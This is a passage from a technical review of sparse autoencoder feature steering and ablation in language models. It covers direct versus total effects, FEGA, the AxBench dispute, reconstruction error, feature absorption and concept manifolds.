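| Steering, with an instruction to return to the topic after straying | 14.8% |
| No steering | 0% |

Ablating the selected features also reduced successful restarts by 30 to 45 per cent on 20 new questions, so the effect isn't specific to the questions used to find the features. Most of the behaviour remained, however. Roughly half of the 26 features were more active on matching answers than on mismatched ones, so together they aren't a simple detector for off-topic text.

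Off-topic text alone can make a model restart its answer, even when there is no edit in its activations to detect. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of those restarts improved the answer. Steering the model on the same questions reduced restarts to 2 to 3 per cent of cases, and only about half of those improved the answer.

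McKenzie and colleagues also investigated why the steered model stays on topic after a restart. Steered text scored 8.7 with no prefix and 30.4 after an on-topic prefix, while the text that naturally followed a restart scored 54.5. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains only about half of the improvement. However, they took the natural examples from responses in which the later attempt had scored higher than the first, which could explain part of the remaining gap.

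The judge counted only explicit restarts, so the main rate misses any gradual return to the topic. The SAE for Llama-3.3-70B came from layer 50, but the steering took place at layer 33, where the SAE's decoder vectors may not match the features the model uses. Vectors derived from Wikipedia articles at layer 33 gave a similar rate, which suggests that any such mismatch didn't cause the restarts.

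The derivative of a single logit can't predict whether the model will restart its answer several sentences later, so even a gain that is accurate for the next token may overstate how far the whole response will stray from the topic. An average score may also not distinguish a response that never left the topic from one that left and returned.

### Reporting direct and total effects separately

If ablating a feature barely changes the output, the feature may contribute little, or it may contribute a lot that later layers and normalisation replace. The total effect alone can't distinguish these cases. For an edit $\delta$ and a chosen logit, four measurements can:

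1. Run the model without the edit, and store the output of every later layer and the final normalisation divisor.
2. Add the edit, but keep all of these stored values. The change in the logit is the direct effect.
3. Recompute the divisor while keeping the stored layer outputs. The additional change comes from the final normalisation.
4. Run the edited model normally. The change from the unedited run is the total effect, and what remains after subtracting the changes in steps 2 and 3 is the response of the later layers.

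Two invented features show why the separation matters:

| Change in the logit after ablation | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Final normalisation | 0 | +0.25 |
| Later layers | 0 | +0.55 |
| Total effect | −0.20 | −0.20 |

Someone who wants to change the output on these prompts can treat A and B alike, because only the total effect matters. But B's total is small because two large effects nearly cancel. On prompts where later layers compensate less, ablating B could lower the logit by most of a unit. There is no sign in the table of a similar risk for A.

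Some features act mainly through later layers, so the response of those layers to an edit isn't always a correction. It counts as self-repair only when it opposes the edit's direct effect. Because self-repair varies so much from token to token, researchers should also report how much the direct and total effects vary across prompts. An average total effect near zero can result from full compensation on every prompt, or from too little on some and too much on others.

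## Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

A dictionary entry stores a feature's gain averaged over many prompts. This average predicts the effect on a new prompt well only if the feature has similar effects across contexts. It may not, because self-repair varies from token to token and the feature's role in the computation may depend on the prompt. To measure the variation, researchers edit the same feature in many contexts and compare the changes in all the logits, instead of averaging the change in a single logit.

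### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, call their version of this test Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For each context $c$ in which feature $j$ is active, they run the later layers twice, once on the SAE's reconstruction and once on the reconstruction without the feature:

$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \varphi^{(c)}\big(\hat x - f_j(x)\, d_j\big) - \varphi^{(c)}(\hat x).$$

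The function $\varphi^{(c)}$ returns the logits of all tokens at the target position, so $\Delta_j^{(c)}$ has one entry for each token in the vocabulary. Both runs omit the reconstruction error, so the feature's effect may differ in the intact model. The removed vector always points along $d_j$, so if the logit changes point in different directions across contexts, the later layers must cause the difference.

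FEGA scales each logit change to unit length, which gives a direction $v_i$ for each of $n$ contexts, and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature moves the logits in nearly the same direction in every context. A low value can have several causes. An invented example with four contexts illustrates them, where $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors.

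| Directions of the four effects | $C$ | Class |
|---|---|---|
| $u,\ u,\ u,\ u$ | 1 | Directed ray |
| $u,\ u,\ -u,\ -u$ | −0.33 | Axis |
| $u,\ u,\ w,\ w$ | 0.33 | Directional mixture |
| Spread over one plane, at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° | 0.24 | Low-dimensional |
| All perpendicular to one another | 0 | Diffuse |

FEGA tests for these patterns in a fixed order, from a directed ray to a span of up to eight dimensions and then to low-dimensional variation around an average direction. Each feature gets the first label whose test it passes. If it passes none, FEGA checks for weaker evidence of a pattern. It labels effects "unresolved" if they are diffuse or need many dimensions, and "undefined" if they fit no description. Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no classification. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoffs aren't universal constants, so other cutoffs would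 change the share of features in each class.

### Values and pointers

Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what a feature is for. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information. A feature for Paris may matter both when the prompt asks for the capital of France and when it compares tourist destinations. A pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, so a feature that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The terms come from programming, where a pointer stores the location of a value instead of the value itself.

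The experiments used Gemma-2-2B, with edits after layer 12, and three SAEs (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka) with about 65,000 features each. The features and contexts came from five tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Literal Sequence Copying | Find an earlier copy of a random word pattern and repeat the word that followed it | Pointer-like |
| Word Content | Give the label that the prompt assigned to certain trigger words | Pointer-like |
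| PrOntoQA | Complete a rule about invented words, such as "Every storpist is a" | Pointer-like |
| Token Translation | Translate a word after several examples | Mixed |
| RAVEL | Name the country of a city | Value-like |

For the first four tasks, Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active at the last token on at least 90 per cent of the examples. This gave 4 to 78 features for each combination of task and SAE. For RAVEL, they searched for features that could change the model's answer from one city's country to another's, and found 2,828 to 12,900 per SAE. None of the features selected for RAVEL were selected for another task.

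The table gives the share of features in each class, excluding features with too few contexts. The last column combines the first four tasks and all three SAEs, and counts a feature once for every task that selected it.

| Class | RAVEL, ReLU | RAVEL, TopK | RAVEL, Matryoshka | Other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
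| Low-dimensional | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Unresolved | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| Number of features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Of the 10,632 value-like features with enough contexts, only 25 had effects along a single direction. About a fifth had effects that varied within a few dimensions, compared with 3 of the 239 pointer-like features. Directed rays were no rarer among the pointer-like features, but three cases are too few to compare. Being in the large undefined class shows little about a feature's effects, except that they failed the test for a single direction.

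Features can matter even when they lack a consistent direction. When Hoang and colleagues ablated the nine TopK features selected for Word Content, this time keeping the reconstruction error, accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. Ablating nine control features with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. Across the four tasks and three SAEs, ablating the selected features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than ablating the controls.

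The contrast between values and pointers is plausible, but other differences between the two groups of features could contribute to it. The RAVEL contexts all concern cities and countries, so effects in those contexts are likely to be more similar than effects on randomly chosen words. The two groups were also selected by different methods. The results cover only one layer of one model, with at most 64 contexts per feature.

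A feature can also have a stable gain without its effects forming a directed ray. Suppose that removing a feature changes three logits by $(-1, 3, 0)$ in one context and by $(-1, 0, 3)$ in another. The cosine similarity between these effects is only 0.1, but the first logit falls by 1 both times, so the feature's effect on that logit is stable. For a copying feature, one could track the logit of whichever word the model should copy, which might respond consistently even though the word changes. Conversely, a directed ray doesn't guarantee a stable gain. FEGA ignores the length of each effect when it assigns a class, so effects can form a directed ray even if the logits move five times as far in one context as in another.

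The results are therefore evidence against treating a feature as a fixed change to all the logits. They don't show whether its gain on one well-chosen output is stable across contexts.

### Predicting side effects before steering

If consistent features are rare, it would help to find them without steering along every direction in the dictionary. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Evan Duan tried to do this for 300 SAE features from each of four models: GPT-2-Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. He added a feature's decoder vector once at the last token of passages from Wikipedia and measured two properties of the result.

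Stability describes whether the logits move along the same line in every context. With $\Delta_i$ the change in context $i$ and $\bar\Delta$ the average change,

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\big| .$$

A signed version omits the absolute value, so opposite effects lower the score. Collateral spread is the average number of features in a later layer's SAE whose activation changes by more than 0.05. Duan counted these within a fixed panel of frequently active features. For the main comparison, he divided the count by the average length of the logit change, so that a feature would not score low just because it had little effect.

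The predictors can be computed without intervening on the model. They include how similar a feature's decoder vector is to its nearest neighbours, how often the feature is active, which other features are active at the same time, and how large its projection on the unembedding is. Duan combined these statistics in a regression and tested it on features left out of the fit.

He then ranked further unseen features by their predicted cleanliness and steered on new text with the top and bottom groups, each containing 25 to 32 features. The table gives the rank correlations between predicted and measured values, then the results for the two groups. The correlation for spread uses the plain count, while the last column divides that count by the size of the effect.

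| Model | Correlation, signed stability | Correlation, spread | Stability, clean and messy groups | Spread per effect, clean and messy groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61, 0.54 | 3.49, 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.80 | 0.68, 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.17, 0.21 | 0.43, 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.21, 0.28 |

Correlations of this size are good enough for shortlisting features but not for trusting the forecast for any single one. The clean group was significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2-Small. In Pythia-70M it was better only on stability, and in the two larger models only on spread, where the improvement for Gemma-2-2B was tiny. When Duan replaced the Llama dictionary with one four times as wide, the predictions still beat simple baselines, but choosing features this way helped less reliably.

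The differences between models are much larger than the difference between the clean and messy groups. At a stability of 0.2, the average direction accounts for only about 4 per cent of the squared length of a typical effect. This agrees with the FEGA result for Gemma-2-2B, even though Duan used a different SAE and added features instead of removing them.

The number of blocks after the edit may explain part of the difference. Pythia-70M had one, GPT-2-Small had four, Gemma-2-2B had 13 and Llama-3.1-8B had 15. More blocks give the context more opportunities to alter the effect, but the four settings also differ in model, dictionary and relative edit size, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

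The edits were probably too small to change much text. In Llama, the average logit change had a length of about 12.8, which is only 0.04 logits per token across a vocabulary of about 128,000. In GPT-2-Small, the clean group's advantage in spread faded when Duan doubled the steering strength.

### The dispute over steering quality

A model can stray from the topic or correct itself over a long response, so researchers also judge steering on generated text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the *AxBench* benchmark to compare ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers, and concluded that SAEs were not competitive even with simple methods. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that choosing better features and labels removes much of the gap.

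AxBench gives a model ordinary instructions, steers it towards an unrelated concept, and asks another language model to rate the response from 0 to 2 on three scales. The concept score $K$ measures how well the response includes the concept, the instruction score $I$ how well it addresses the request, and the fluency score $F$ how well it reads. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/K + 1/I + 1/F},$$

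which is zero if any of the three is zero.

Jørgensen and Hansen give two examples of this scoring. When steered with an "alcohol" feature, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. The response received ratings of 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. When steered with a "China" feature and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model described the sights of Beijing. That response received a concept rating of 2 but an instruction rating of 0, so its overall score was 0.

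Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to score the method. The table gives the average overall scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
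| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Linear probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

LoRA trains a small correction to the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction to detect the concept and to make the desired responses more likely. It adds a vector to the residual stream, as SAE steering does, so the low SAE scores don't show that steering along one direction is inherently weak. SAE features also scored higher than linear probe directions, and difference of means scored only slightly higher than SAE features in the later layers.

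All the concepts came from a public list of automatically generated descriptions of these SAEs' features, so each concept already had a matching feature. But the descriptions summarise the text that activates a feature, not the text it promotes. Wu and colleagues also tried choosing features by how well they separated examples with and without the concept. This raised the average detection score from 0.70 to 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, but the average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the quality of the descriptions, which often name individual words and miss broader ideas.

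Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from elsewhere. Users of the Stack Exchange forums tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", so one can check which features are active in posts with a given tag. A feature predicts the tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. With TP the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed posts, the match score is

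$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + q\,\mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}, \qquad q = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)} ,$$

where $\pi$ is the share of posts with the tag and $\pi_0$ is set to 0.001. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, $q$ is about 10, so a false alarm costs ten times as much as a missed post. The score therefore favours features that are active almost only when the tag applies.

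They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and dropped features with a low output score, the measure Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed for finding features that steer well. They kept the 50 best matches from the rest.

| | AxBench | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Automatic descriptions of activating text | Tags chosen by forum users |
| Features | A sample of 500 per layer | The 50 best matches with a tag |
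| Layers in Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| Edit | Adding a fixed vector | Clamping at every token |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |
| SAE score | 0.19 and 0.14 | Close to AxBench's LoRA scores (about 0.6) on several forums |

The two papers use the same scoring method and model but different layers and concepts, so their SAE scores are for different tasks. Jørgensen and Hansen also show their scores only in plots. Their test of 100 randomly chosen features with the original automatic descriptions is the closest to a direct comparison. It gave scores largely consistent with AxBench, so their edit or their version of the benchmark is unlikely to account for most of the improvement.

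They also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each feature. But Wu and colleagues report choosing a strength for each concept in AxBench, so this is probably not an important difference.

Better labels made prompting more effective too, and it still outperformed SAE steering overall. The gap mostly closed on the concept score alone, and the remaining overall gap was largely because steering reduced fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as a form of controlled damage and consider it more useful for checking what a feature does than for controlling a deployed model.

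The features Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones even with the original descriptions in place of the new labels. Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which surprised them because no other part of the selection measured an effect on the model.

This can be consistent with the evidence that activation is a poor guide to effects, because the features are selected differently. AxBench starts with a concept and selects a feature for it, whereas the reply starts with the whole dictionary and keeps the few features that match some popular topic unusually well. These strong matches may often steer well even if activation is a poor guide for ordinary features, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no such match.

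Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their feature selection on layer 32 and seven of the eleven forums, and it also worked at layer 17, which they had held out. But the same procedure did not steer Llama-3.1-8B well. Their reply therefore shows that AxBench underestimated what selected features can do in Gemma-2-9B, but it doesn't overturn the finding that prompting works better.

### Interpretability is a weak guide to steering

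In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature, and they measured steering with AxBench's scoring method.

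The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. In a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared for those with hundreds of active features per token.

Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer well by amplifying each one and measuring the change in the model's confidence. With $p_1, \dots, p_k$ the probabilities of the $k$ most likely next tokens, they compute

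$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \ln p_j$$

before and after the edit, and prefer features that change it most in either direction. The measure ignores which tokens become more likely, so it finds influential features, not features for a particular concept.

| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
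| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting features at least doubled the steering score in every model, which supports the argument, made in reply to AxBench, that the choice of features matters. But Wang and colleagues evaluated several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may have inflated the final scores. They also report an average improvement of 52.5 per cent over the output score, which is larger than the 41, 37 and 13 per cent implied by the averages in the table.

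They also conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once one selects the best features. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, but this shows only that interpretability doesn't predict the size of that gain. More interpretable SAEs could still steer better after selection. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100 per cent, but the more interpretable SAE still scores twice as high.

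### Effects beyond the target behaviour

A feature that steers well towards one behaviour can also change others. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports an attempt to make a model safer by amplifying features that mediate refusal. The model became more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its safety training), including those spread over several turns of conversation. But its performance fell on several benchmarks apparently unrelated to refusal, even when the inputs were safe.

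The proposed explanation for the loss is that refusal features are entangled with the model's general abilities. A simpler possibility is that any sufficiently large vector would do similar damage, because normalisation shrinks everything else in the residual stream. Steering along random directions of the same length would help distinguish these explanations. The average gain on refusal does not reveal the loss, because it measures a different output on different prompts. Steering only when a detector flags a prompt as harmful could avoid some of the loss, provided the detector rarely flags safe prompts.

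Ablating a feature can also change less than its visible effect suggests. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that ablating a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's French output. The model could still understand French, and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, were intact. The paper concludes that such edits bias a model's output without changing its underlying knowledge.

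The French result is nearly the reverse of the Spanish-to-French swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not change the language the model wrote in. Someone who ablates a feature to remove a capability should therefore test comprehension as well as production. Even if both disappear, the knowledge may remain in the weights and be accessible through features the edit left alone.

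## What a sparse decomposition leaves out

An ablation can fail to remove a concept completely because the edited feature doesn't contain all of it. The rest may lie in the reconstruction error, in a more specific feature, or along a curve that no single direction follows. These failures could occur even if all later layers were linear, so a more accurate gain would not correct them.

### What the reconstruction error contains

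The usual measure of reconstruction error is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average stream vector. It gives every direction the same weight, although later layers respond to some far more than to others. Researchers therefore also substitute $\hat x$ for $x$ and measure how much the model's cross-entropy rises. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

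An edit that preserves the error also preserves any part of the concept that the error contains. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map from the stream $x$ predicts the error $\varepsilon$. They used SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, fitting the map on 150,000 tokens and testing it on another 97,000. The map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. A similar regression explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length.

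We would expect missing features to produce a linear relationship between the error and the input $x$. If the dictionary has nothing along a unit direction $u$, the error contains $(u\cdot x)\,u$ on every token, which is linear in $x$. An SAE that returned every vector 10 per cent too short would also have a perfectly predictable error, but Engels and colleagues found that such shrinkage isn't the main cause.

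The unpredictable part is harder to remove. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries of the same sparsity grew wider, so the extra features reduced only the predictable part. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it worse and had features that were harder to interpret. Using gradient pursuit instead of the encoder to choose the activations reduced the unpredictable part only slightly. Both parts raised the cross-entropy in proportion to their size.

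Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether SAE errors are unusually damaging. An early comparison found that these errors raised the loss more than random vectors of equal length. The gap disappeared when researchers used differences between real activations as the random vectors. The same problem with baselines arose for activation plateaus.

### Ablating the error and restoring later features

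An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B tested the error's role in one task. In prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate", the model must choose a plural verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers replaced the residual-stream error at the last token with its average over the dataset, in all but the final two layers. They then restored selected SAE features to their values from the original run. A score of 1 means the model prefers the correct verb as strongly as it did originally, and 0 means it does no better than with every feature and error replaced by its average.

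| Features restored after ablating the error | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.13 |
| The most important feature at layer 18 | No improvement |
| The top 25 at layer 18 | About 0.6 |
| The top 25 at layers 18 and 19 | About 0.8 |
| The top 3 at layers 16 to 21 | About 1 |

Most of the damage therefore reached the output through a few later features. This is weaker evidence about what the error contains, because by layer 21 the stream may hold the subject's grammatical number in nearly finished form, and restoring it there would repair almost any earlier damage. The error could contain ordinary features that the dictionaries missed, or intermediate results that several layers build up together, and restoration doesn't distinguish the two.

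The researchers kept only the one-third of prompts on which the model strongly preferred the correct verb. The score divides by the difference between the original and fully ablated results, so it can be extreme when that difference is small. For one set of about 1,000 features and errors, removing the other prompts lowered the average score from 0.83 to 0.53.

### Errors across several layers

To limit the shift that a replacement at one layer causes in the inputs of later SAEs, *ReSAE* trains each later SAE only on what the previous selected layer doesn't predict. For two selected layers with stream vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$, it fits a linear map with a constant and trains the second SAE on the residual:

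$$r = h_2 - (A h_1 + c), \qquad \hat h_2 = A\hat h_1 + c + \hat r .$$

When the model runs with both replacements, the method computes the residual from the reconstruction $\hat h_1$ instead of the original $h_1$. Suppose, in one dimension, that $A = 1$, $c = 0$, $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$, so the second SAE was trained on a residual of 1. If the first reconstruction is 1.5 and the model carries the error forward, the second layer receives 2.5. An ordinary SAE would have to encode 2.5 instead of the 3 it was trained on, but the residual is $2.5 - 1.5 = 1$, as in training. The final value is 2.5 instead of 3, so the first error remains, but it doesn't cause a second one.

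Replacing between four and seven layers of Gemma-2-9B raised cross-entropy by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary SAEs and by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised ones. A rise of 1 means the typical probability of the correct token fell by nearly two-thirds, so even the residualised SAEs badly damaged the model. When each residualised SAE received activations from an undamaged run, the rise was at most 0.06, so nearly all the damage came from the altered inputs.

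The comparison favours the residualised method because its reconstruction at the last selected layer sums contributions from the dictionaries at all selected layers, giving it up to seven times as many active features as an ordinary SAE uses there. In Pythia-1.4B, the method's performance advantage also depended on sparsity. When the replacements ran in sequence with fewer than 160 active features per layer, ordinary SAEs preserved the model's predictions better.

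The residualised SAEs did this despite reconstructing less of the stream's variance in Pythia-1.4B (78 to 86 per cent, compared with 82 to 90 for ordinary SAEs), so ranking the two methods by FVU alone would have put them in the wrong order at the larger budgets. With ordinary SAEs, replacing four layers together did much less damage than the sum of the four separate replacements, perhaps because each replacement loses some of the same information. For residualised SAEs with at least 80 active features, the sum was closer to the damage from replacing all four together.

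Ablation results are mixed. In most settings, removing the features for a chosen concept changed the matching classifier more selectively with residualised SAEs than with ordinary ones. But in Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs usually scored higher on a test of removing a misleading attribute while keeping the useful information. This may be because a residualised feature contains only what is new at its layer, so ablating it leaves in place whatever the linear map carries forward.

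### Splitting and absorption

Even when reconstruction is perfect, the features can divide a concept inconveniently. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation as a whole. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the general category may still be what affects the model's behaviour. Ablating the comma feature would then remove the category only at commas. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as the case where the specific features together cover the general one with almost no overlap. Under that definition, ablating the whole group should remove the category everywhere.

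Absorption is harder to notice because the dictionary does contain a general feature, but that feature is inactive on some inputs it should cover. *Tree SAE* describes a feature for female names that is active on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because another feature specialises in "Lily".

Shi and colleagues restate a proof that training can reward such a gap. Let the perpendicular unit vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the model's directions for a female name and for "Lily" in particular. The stream is $w_1$ on "Mary" and $w_1 + w_2$ on "Lily". A dictionary with these two directions needs two activations of 1 on "Lily", which gives an L1 penalty of 2. If we replace the second direction with $(w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt2$, this feature alone reproduces the vector for "Lily" with an activation of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$, and the general feature's activation can be 0. Both dictionaries reconstruct every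 vector exactly, but the second has a lower penalty.

Suppose someone wants to remove the model's tendency to continue with "she", and the output $y = w_1\cdot x$ is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". In the second dictionary, the possible edits change $y$ as follows:

| Edit | On "Mary" | On "Lily" |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the general feature | −1 | 0 |
| Ablate the "Lily" feature | 0 | −1, and the name itself disappears |
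| Subtract $(w_1\cdot x)\,w_1$ | −1 | −1 |

If 20 of 100 prompts contain "Lily", ablating the general feature does nothing on those 20 and lowers the output by 0.8 on average. The average would be the same if the edit were slightly weak on every prompt. The output is linear, so the first-order prediction is exact on every prompt and its error doesn't reveal the gap. An entry's gain doesn't reveal it either if it was measured only on prompts where the feature is active. The test prompts have to be chosen using the concept (here, a list of female names) rather than the feature's activations.

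The intervention in the last row removes the stream's component along the general feature's direction. It doesn't use the encoder, so it applies to both names. In a real dictionary, where directions overlap, it would also remove parts of other features. Steering along $w_1$ also avoids the gap, because it adds the same vector on every prompt.

Shi and colleagues report that average absorption rates in a broad set of dictionaries reached about 0.35 and rose with width and sparsity. Wider dictionaries may therefore have less reconstruction error but more gaps in their general features. The rates come from comparing SAE features with the directions of trained probes, so they are only as reliable as those probes.

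Matryoshka SAEs should reduce absorption, because their first block of features can't rely on the more specific ones. *C$^{2}$R* (2026) instead adds a training penalty. It treats both splitting and absorption as cases where one feature takes over part of another's direction.

### Several sums for the same vector

Even a dictionary with no error and no gaps isn't unique, which is one reason why SAEs from different training seeds can disagree. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many TopK SAEs can perfectly reconstruct data that vary along just one direction $v$. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and the two unit-length features

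$$d_+ = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta), \qquad d_- = (\cos\theta,\ -\sin\theta).$$

With $\theta = 60°$, the vector $(2, 0)$ equals $2d_+ + 2d_-$. Ablating $d_+$ leaves $(1, -1.73)$, so the edit halves the component along $v$ and adds a perpendicular component of size 1.73, where the stream had none. At 80° the added component would be 5.67, and it grows without limit as the angle approaches 90°. If the dictionary had the single direction $v$ instead, ablating it would leave $(0, 0)$.

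The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. An L1 penalty would discourage this one, since its activations add up to 4 instead of 2, but a TopK SAE limits only the number of active features.

Overlap between feature directions can also affect steering when it doesn't affect reconstruction. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interference between two features as $(d_i\cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]$, which is zero if the features are never active together, however similar their directions. The paper found that in Pythia-160M, SAEs with constrained encoders mainly reduced the overlap between features that do occur together. Steering can combine features that never occur together in real text, and training puts little pressure on those pairs to be perpendicular.

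### Concepts that may lie on a curve

The days of the week fit naturally on a circle, where every day is equally close to its two neighbours. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends although they are adjacent. Years are similar when they are close in time, but years a decade apart are also similar because they share a last digit. A representation that reflects both similarities would have to bend.

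*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (May 2026) proposes that a model's outputs have a similar shape to its internal representations. For example, a model asked which day is four days after Monday should give most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. The paper recommends steering along the curve fitted to the representations instead of in a straight line.

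In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) recorded activations at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that differed only in one property, such as age, temperature, colour or day. The activations for each property formed a smooth curve or surface within a few dimensions. Moving the activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for another also changed the token probabilities smoothly.

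An SAE could represent such a curve in several ways. A circle lies in a plane, so four features, one for each direction along the plane's two axes, can reproduce every point on it. Bhalla and colleagues call it capture when a small group of features is shared across the curve like this. Alternatively, each feature can cover only a short stretch of the curve. They call this shattering if the stretches hardly overlap, and dilution if many redundant features overlap.

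They tested five SAE designs and found mostly dilution. Reconstructing a curve took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied. On the curve for years, some features followed the last digit and were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade. On the curve for days of the week, different features dominated around different days. Features for the same curve didn't reliably have similar decoder directions, so grouping them by which ones were active together worked better than grouping them by direction.

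To see how tiling affects steering, we can place the seven days evenly on a circle of radius 1, with one feature direction pointing at each. The residual stream starts at Monday, and we add $\alpha$ times the Thursday direction, which is three days, or about 154 degrees, away.

| $\alpha$ | Distance from the centre | Nearest position on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Monday |
| 1 | 0.45 | Midway between Tuesday and Wednesday |
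| 1.8 | 1 | Midway between Wednesday and Thursday |
| 5 | 4.1 | Close to Thursday |

At $\alpha = 1$ the vector is less than half as long as the vector for any real day, and at $\alpha = 5$ it is four times as long. Removing the Monday feature and adding the Thursday feature would give exactly the Thursday vector, so swapping two features can avoid a problem caused by steering along only one. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering with single features is often ineffective because it leaves the curve. This is plausible, but their evidence of smooth steering comes from moving between averages, and it doesn't show how much the curve contributes to the failure of single features.

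### Whether tiling crowds out rare features

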